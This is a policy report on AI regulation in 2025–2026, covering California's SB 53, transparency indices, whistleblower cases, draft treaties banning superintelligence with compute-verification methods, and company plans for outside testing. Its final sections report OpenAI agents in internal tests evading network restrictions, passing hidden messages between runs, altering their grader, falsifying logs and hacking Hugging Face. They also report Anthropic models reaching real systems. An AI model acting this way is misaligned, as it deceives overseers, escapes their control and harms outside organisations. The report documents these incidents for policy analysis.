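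The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. In November, Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and the power to order emergency shutdowns, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). In December, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also make companies disclose incidents like the Hugging Face hack.

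### Models used only inside a company

One of the models in that hack was unreleased. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, had warned about such models. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. A company might keep its best model for itself because the model can do AI research, which is scarce and valuable work. Using the model to develop the next one faster then benefits the company more than selling access and alerting competitors.

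Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could help build its successors and, in the process, gain access to more of the company's computers and research. The company itself could also gain enough economic or political power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside it noticed. Stix and colleagues present both as scenarios and acknowledge that little public information exists about how companies use their internal models.

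Stix and colleagues found that, even before a product reaches the market, rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides often require risk assessments and limit who may handle a substance during research. They recommend that AI companies take similar precautions by testing a model for hidden goals before their own staff use it widely, setting up a board to oversee internal use, and giving selected government agencies a description of the model's abilities and safeguards.

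SB 53 covers part of this. A company's framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule.

If a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research and releases it in September, the public report is due in September. The state may receive a summary by April, but that summary is exempt from public records requests, and the company decides how thorough the assessment behind it is. Arnold and Llerena point out that a law that makes companies report their assessments without setting a minimum standard gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones. The statute expressly lets California share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature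 or the federal government. That permission doesn't cover internal-use summaries, so the officials best placed to respond to a national security problem might never see one.

The EU's AI Act has a different gap, because it mainly covers models that companies place on the European market and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. A company that kept its most capable model for its own research could argue that the Act's duties did not yet apply.

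### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could replace these state laws with a federal one or forbid them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws standing in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force that the Justice Department set up to contest such laws would have to persuade a court.

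The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that the draft's sponsors had not formally introduced it by early December 2026. Supporters of a single standard argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. So far companies face a smaller burden than that, because New York and Illinois largely copied California's rules.

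What a federal law requires matters more than how many sets of rules companies must follow. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that Congress should do more than copy California's law. It proposes barring companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and empowering agencies to set standards. It also notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can fix an outdated law relatively easily. A weak federal law that blocked state laws could stay in place much longer.

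### What transparency scores measure

Few people have time to read and compare hundreds of pages of safety reports, so researchers have scored the companies. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford, checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, such as whether a company disclosed the data and computing power it used for training. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition used some new indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so part of the fall may come from these changes.

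The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, tries to judge safety directly. A panel of experts grades companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and none of the eight companies scored above a D for their plans to keep control of AI at or beyond human level. KQED reported that by mid-2026 the institute was assessing nine companies and warned that many were quietly walking back their safety commitments.

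A transparency score measures how much a company discloses, whether the news is good or bad. A company that published 95 harmless facts and hid a failed test for bioweapons risk would outscore one that published 60 facts including the failure. IBM's score of 95 is therefore no evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's. The institute's grades come closer to what the public wants to know, but they depend on the panel's judgement and on evidence that companies chose to release. Neither index can cover a model that its developer has kept secret.

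These scores are still useful for spotting omissions. If 12 companies disclose how they secure their models and one does not, a customer or legislator can ask why. But the scores mainly put pressure on companies that care about their reputation with customers and legislators, and a company can raise its score by publishing more without making anything safer.

### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

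Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report each month on what the company has done about it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

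The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who trains a model and sees an alarming test result may not qualify. She could still use California's general whistleblower law, but that mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous AI development is legal.

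On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Balesni had earlier co-written *AI Behind Closed Doors*. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

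Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right, and both could be partly true. Staff might break a reasonable confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs. A company that lets evaluators see unreleased models has a legitimate interest in controlling what information gets out.

SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who reports a concern to an outside evaluator, because evaluators are not among the people to whom staff may safely report. Even a company that embeds evaluators, with lasting access to its staff and models, can still discipline an employee for telling them too much. If a covered employee took the same concern to the attorney general, the company would face a much heavier burden of proof. Adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients would close this gap, provided the law also required them to protect trade secrets.

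### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand a company's internal documents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

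The FTC does not need a new AI law because it is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a safeguard that it does not use, the FTC can treat the claim as deception. This gives published safety promises some force throughout the United States. It also gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer promises, because vague ones are hard to prove false. California's law counters this by requiring companies to publish a framework on specified subjects, but lets them decide how exact their commitments are. The inquiries could also cover problems that no company had to report to a state. By early December the FTC had not announced any finding against either company.

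### Licensed private regulators

Ball wants government-licensed private certifiers to do much of this checking. Developers would opt in to gain protection from some injury lawsuits, and the certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of verification. Certifiers would assess whole companies instead of individual models, so they could also check internal models and everyday research practices. A certifier could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

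California has adopted a weaker version of Ball's proposal. The law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. If someone later sues an audited company, the audit is relevant to its liability but does not settle it. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the bill, when he wrote his proposal. He now works at OpenAI. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

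The main worry about such schemes is that companies choose their own examiners. If one certifier fails 20% of applicants and another fails 5%, a developer with something to hide will prefer the second, and the first will lose business. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate risky mortgage investments. Ball proposes that the government supervise certifiers, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. But to catch a lenient certifier, officials would need to understand frontier AI well enough to check its work, and Ball favors private certifiers partly because he doubts that government can keep up.

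Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers public agencies that set and enforce standards, which makes it clearer whom voters can blame. An agency could combine the two approaches by making certification compulsory, assigning certifiers to companies at random and leaving the technical work to the certifiers. Developers could then no longer choose a lenient certifier, though they would also lose the freedom Ball's plan gives them to decline certification.

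### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one, and a description of weak points in a company's network could help a thief steal the model. Competitors could copy training methods that cost billions of dollars to develop. If disclosure destroyed the value of that work, companies would have less reason to do it or to record it honestly.

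SB 53 lets developers remove such information from what they publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law gives no agency an explicit right to inspect that version routinely, so an overbroad redaction may remain unless an investigator demands the original. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly incident reports from 2027, but these can include only anonymous, combined information. With so few frontier companies, even combined information may either identify one of them or reveal very little.

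Giving different people different amounts of detail resolves most of the conflict. Suppose a company tests its safeguards with 10,000 attempts to extract dangerous information and 200 succeed. It can safely tell the public the 2% success rate, how it ran the test and whether it released the model anyway. A qualified examiner needs to see the 200 successful attempts, because one that yields a working recipe matters far more than 199 that yield nothing useful. Publishing those attempts would help attackers.

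Secrecy also has drawbacks. After the Hugging Face hack, outside researchers and employees of rival companies studied the published facts and asked questions that the first accounts had left unanswered. Arnold and Llerena argue that this public discussion would improve a later investigation. If an AI system has found a way to exploit a software flaw, other companies also need to hear about the flaw quickly. A company should therefore have to justify each omission to someone who can read the full original and order it to publish more.

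## 2025 and 2026: draft treaties to prohibit superintelligence and how they would be verified

Transparency laws let a company train any model it likes, as long as it publishes how it handles the risks. In October 2025, a campaign's Statement on Superintelligence called on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

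Tens of thousands of people signed. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, counts more than 800 prominent figures among them in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. They included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Many signatories wanted work on other kinds of AI to continue. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, favoured rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but not of autonomous machines that nobody knows how to control.

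The institute organised the statement and published it with a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or never to build it. Only 5% preferred fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on this issue, and endorsing a safety condition in a survey is easier than accepting the drawbacks of a ban.

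The statement did not specify who would judge when its conditions were met or how governments would detect cheating. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, proposed detailed answers.

### A treaty in fifteen articles

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call the treaty's numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

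Articles I and II commit each country not to build superintelligence and to help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop others. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its technical limits aims at superintelligence.

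Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus. It appoints a director-general to run a technical body that manages the detailed rules. Either country can veto that body's decisions. If a delay would be dangerous, the director-general can change a threshold for 30 days without asking the council.

**Article IV** limits how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model.

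| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The ban would cover training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the computing power that triggers California's disclosure law. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

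**Articles V to VII** deal with chips. Within 120 days, each country must register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and put it in a facility open to inspection. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors cannot establish what a cluster is being used for, its owner must switch it off.

**Articles VIII and IX** restrict research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, help people train models across scattered sites, or produce better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible.

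Articles X and XI cover suspected cheating. A country must explain itself within five days of a complaint and admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council orders an inspection. But the council orders one only by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, could each block an inspection of its own territory. If one did, the other would have to rely on its own satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom other countries must offer asylum.

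Article XII lets countries sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those in countries that never signed, as a last resort after measures such as sanctions. Members agree not to retaliate against a measured attack. Scher and colleagues base this on the right to self-defence in the United Nations Charter. But the charter mentions self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Non-members would also find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, although they could still rent monitored chips in member countries.

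**Articles XIII to XV** cover testing new models, changing the treaty and leaving it. The council can amend the text by itself, while other members can only make recommendations. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members may still attack it if it then pursues superintelligence.

### What a company could still do

An AI company could still sell access to its existing models. It could keep its chips and, in most cases, its large data centres. Smaller clusters might have to move to a monitored site, where their owners would use them remotely. The company could train small models without permission but would need permission for medium-sized ones. It could also develop specialised products such as diagnostic tools, and the technical body could exempt self-driving cars and medical technology from the limits.

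Under the draft treaty, a company could not train a larger general model, look for better training methods or design more efficient AI chips. On the draft's assumptions, a run of 10^24 operations takes one H100 about 280,000 hours, which would cost $560,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. The ban would therefore stop start-ups and universities as well as frontier companies, whose valuations rest largely on the models they expect to build next.

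The draft gives outsiders far more power over companies than the arrangements OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but by then the company has the model and can use it internally. Under the draft, either an American or a Chinese inspector could refuse permission to begin training.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

The draft treaty would let anyone link up to sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, without registering them. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and spend half their capacity on useful work. Each chip then performs about 10^15 operations a second, and all sixteen perform 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

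Larger clusters are much faster, so inspectors need to find them sooner.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When the draft's timetable expects registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under the timetable, governments would catch most clusters just before they could finish an illegal training run, but would probably miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest ones.

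Sixteen chips running for 73 days could exceed the separate limit on retraining existing models. Ten hidden clusters of that size, linked over the internet, could in principle train a new model to the 10^24 limit in the same time. The draft forbids linking clusters this way, but inspectors would have to detect any violation.

### Ways to catch a cheat

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check compliance with such agreements. Scher and Thiergart assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evading the rules.

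The simplest tool is a registry of who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has kept a central record of them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Just 1,000 of them, one per cent of the lower figure, would be enough to reach the training limit in 12 days.

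Inspectors can check a chip registry by sampling. If 5% of the chips listed at a site are missing, a random check of 60 listed chips has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors can then use cameras to detect the removal of chips between visits. This would work with today's technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into sensitive buildings.

A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two thousandths of a second means the chip is within 300 km of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, but a government that extracted the key could use it to send replies from another device. One remedy is to put a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could also record what the chip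 is working on.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. The operator could declare every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. To protect both sides' secrets, they would need a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The inspectors would also have to account for nearly all of the computing time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and an illegal run needs only 280,000, or 3.9%. Checks that covered 95% of that time could miss it. A run spread over a year would use only 0.3% of the year's chip-hours.

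A cruder method, limiting how fast chips can exchange data, may work better. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions in text does. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. This would impede training while still letting the company serve its customers, and inspectors would not need to read its code.

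| Method | Cheating it catches | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Diversion of newly made chips | Old or smuggled chips | Less than a year |
| Inspections and cameras | Removal of chips from declared sites | Undeclared sites, and misuse of chips that stay in place | Technically possible now |
| Location checks on the chip | Moving chips elsewhere | Faked replies from a stolen key | At least two years |
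| Secure add-on processor | False reports of location or use | Chips that inspectors cannot find, or secret flaws in the device | One to two years to develop, then a year to install |
| Rerunning declared jobs | False descriptions of a job | Jobs hidden in unchecked hours | Not ready without a trusted data centre |
| Slow outside connections | Large runs across many groups of chips | Training methods that exchange little data | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
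| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Small, loyal teams | Long-established practice |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large secret data centres | Small or well-disguised sites | Already in use |

Governments could not rely on satellites alone. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that searching for secret data centres might work if governments only needed to find those with more than 50,000 AI chips. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. But even 1,000 chips could reach the draft's limit in 12 days. Governments therefore have to track the chips themselves, and their confidence depends on how many they had lost track of before they started.

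Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they study need years of development, although inspectors with enough physical access could often substitute for them. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues still expected good on-chip controls to take another two to five years.

### Miotti's case for a ban

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, has made the political case for this kind of treaty. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning AI training above an agreed amount of computing power. He returned to the idea in June 2026 in the online magazine Persuasion.

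In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear bomb, could pursue aims of its own without a person using it. He also argues that AI is improving much faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that even if one company found a way to keep such a system safe, nothing would stop another from rushing ahead without using that method.

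He thinks a ban is enforceable because so few companies make the necessary equipment. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the American company Nvidia designs most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Frontier data centres also use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

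Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, a September article for Time, urges governments to act soon and not wait for "another warning shot". He argues that better algorithms and chips could make a dangerous project too small to detect within a few years. Under his plan, the United States would first ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Members would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone outside it.

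Miotti answers doubts about international cooperation by noting that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But several countries have built nuclear weapons since then, and a treaty against superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building even one. He is more convincing when he uses the supply chain to explain why governments could slow a large project even if they could not find every small one.

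Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about AI's social effects at Stanford, rejects the premise in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, arguing that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were completing a test that OpenAI had set them, and they stopped once they had finished. That is some evidence against AI spontaneously rebelling. But the agents attacked a company that OpenAI had not asked them to attack, which is less reassuring about control. A far more capable system could do great harm in the same way without any goals of its own.

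Some legislators have proposed national bans. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders referred to the Hugging Face attack when he announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British members of parliament and peers asked their prime minister to support a similar bill by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

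### Defining what to ban

Kaplan objects that no clear test separates superintelligence from today's AI. In his view, intelligence is a loose label for many different skills, so a ban would have to stop all advanced AI research to be sure of stopping the dangerous part.

The American bill shows how hard it is to word a ban. It would prohibit any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's own sponsors say current models can already automate AI research. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that companies now use. People who recklessly broke the law could face criminal penalties.

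Scher and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by limiting computing operations, a rule an inspector could apply without deciding what intelligence is. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Because operations are only a rough substitute, their draft sets the limit well below the point where they expect danger, which would also stop people from building many harmless models.

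Kaplan also notes that a data centre might be streaming films or processing shopping orders rather than running AI. Satellite pictures can't be relied on to show the difference. Inspectors inside the building could tell more easily, because the main AI chips have unusually large amounts of fast memory and specialised circuits that distinguish them from other processors.

### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as training methods improve, the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take a ninth as many, and sixteen H100s could train it in 81 days instead of two years. A single discovery can have a larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold.

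This is why the draft restricts research. It calls such a restriction "normally a bad idea" but presents it as the only way to keep the limits meaningful. Without it, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft cites the American law that has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret since 1946, even when a private person works it out. No court has settled whether that law violates the right to free speech.

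AI research would also be harder to police than chips. A large project needs many people and machines, and someone involved may reveal it, but a few researchers looking for an entirely different approach might need only ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded.

Existing models pose a further difficulty because they can help with the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, so they focused on preventing new training. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Reason, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The draft's reasoning implies that inspectors would now also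 need to monitor what existing models are working on, and Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult that would be.

### Countries that refuse or cheat

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that if governments outlaw superintelligence, "only outlaws will develop it". It says the only real defence is to build a good superintelligence first. Supporters of a ban reply that nobody knows how to build a good one. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop, even with AI's help.

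They agree that a partial ban would fail. They think the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and that someone else might take the lead within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. The treaty therefore needs nearly every country with the means to build advanced AI to join.

Browne and Miotti argue that every government has a reason to join the agreement, because no country benefits from a machine that nobody can control. That argument is persuasive only if leaders believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. If they do, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the others do, and verification may be enough to sustain the agreement. Only the threat of a penalty would restrain a leader who thinks the danger is small and the potential gain enormous.

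*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that some might and calls for strict enforcement. Sanctions and export controls could be effective against a country that needs foreign chips. Military force is less promising. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium afterwards. Bombing a data centre could similarly drive an AI project into hiding.

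The threat is weakest against the treaty's two leading members. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, and nobody else could force either of them to give up its chips if it left the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger options, such as devices that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. The two governments considered much smaller steps in their talks on AI in autumn 2026.

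### Who would hold the power

Dean Ball, who proposed the private certifiers, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. According to Marketing AI Institute, he argued that someone would need permission to build it, probably an international body created for the purpose. A group of governments that already have armies and police would then control the most powerful technology ever made. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

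Supporters can partly answer this by pointing out that scientists might learn a lot about controlling AI from today's models, and that the draft does not require anyone to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also argue that the current path concentrates power more. They think that if a private company built superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it, with very little public oversight.

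Still, Scher and colleagues list a careful, globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the ban, which is close to what Ball fears. The draft does not specify who would run it. While the ban lasted, two governments would decide what AI the rest of the world could train, and one of them does not answer to voters. Monitoring researchers' jobs and interviewing them about their work would also give a repressive government new ways to control scientists. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control between countries as safeguards, but other countries would find it hard to correct a government that ignored these limits at home.

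### Lives lost by waiting

Kaplan's most serious objection is that a ban could block technology that saves lives. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and he believes self-driving vehicles could reduce the economic and social toll by 80 to 90%. AI that can design a virus might also design a vaccine against it.

The draft would allow much of this. It permits research on drugs, medical diagnosis and other specific applications, and names self-driving cars as a possible exemption. Kaplan's examples are therefore a better argument against stopping all advanced AI than against this treaty. His argument is stronger for cures that only a much more capable general system would find.

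The disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year if it went well, but has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. A ten-year delay would lead to about 270 million additional deaths on average (30 million a year for ten years, multiplied by the 90% chance that superintelligence would have gone well). If safety research during the delay cut the risk to 5%, it would save 400 million lives on average. If it cut the risk only to 8%, it would save 160 million, and the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

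These figures count only people alive today. Including future generations would strengthen the case for delay, since extinction would prevent them from existing. A longer ban would need to reduce the risk further to be worthwhile, and Scher and colleagues want to be ready for one lasting decades. They think even a five-year ban might help substantially but might not be enough. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, has suggested slowing development so that superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Nobody has good evidence on how much safer a given delay would make superintelligence.

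## June to September 2026: AI incidents and the companies' calls for outside checks

In the summer of 2026, the heads of three AI companies asked for outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, a smaller step than the treaty that campaigners sought.

### Three plans for a regulator

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June. In it he explains why Anthropic had until then mostly supported milder measures, such as the disclosure law SB 53. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

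He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would have to test every AI model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The private version resembles Dean Ball's certifiers, except that companies could not opt out.

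Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model's deployment, but not its training. Automated research, however, is most dangerous inside the company, before there is anything to release. Unless "deployment" includes a company's own use of a model, the government's veto would come too late to address the fourth risk.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published plans within about five weeks of Amodei's. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent testing before release. They also wanted a single US-led body to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the federal government should have, and Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release.

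The companies would benefit from this arrangement too, because a single American body would spare them differing state and foreign rules. The arrangement is much narrower than the international authority that Altman and his colleagues proposed in 2023.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The Hugging Face hack became public on 16 July, as the third plan came out, but OpenAI's agents had begun acting without authorisation much earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a United Nations scientific panel on what happened between May and July. With no person directing the individual steps, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also altered the program that graded them, falsified their activity logs, and compromised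 parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

- **May:** OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic but did not grasp its wider significance.
- **July:** An audit showed them what it meant.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its own part.
- **23 July:** Anthropic began searching its own test records.
- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its models.

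OpenAI had therefore held some of the evidence for about two months before understanding it. Its first attempt to stop the behaviour also failed. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

The falsified logs also matter legally, because California's reporting duty can depend on whether a model deceived its developer. Public accounts had not established any concealment by 10 August, when the state's emergency office said the hack fell below the reporting threshold. An agency that judges an incident in its first weeks may have to do so before it knows whether the model deceived its developer.

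### Anthropic searches its own records

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three in which Claude models had reached the systems of real organisations. One model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

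These models had less indication that they were doing anything wrong. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, and the models wrongly treated outside systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, and suspended all cybersecurity tests that could reach the internet.

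*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a much wider search that Anthropic described in September. It covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts and raised the total by only one, to four. The same partner had built all four tests. That suggests a fault in the partner's set-up more than a habit across Anthropic's work, though the search may have missed problems its designers didn't know to look for.

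Two of the three organisations in the first review did not know that anyone had accessed their systems until Anthropic told them. They learned of it because Hugging Face had gone public, OpenAI had followed, and Anthropic had then checked its own files. No AI law required Hugging Face to go public. If it had missed the intrusion or kept quiet, the other victims might never have found out.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

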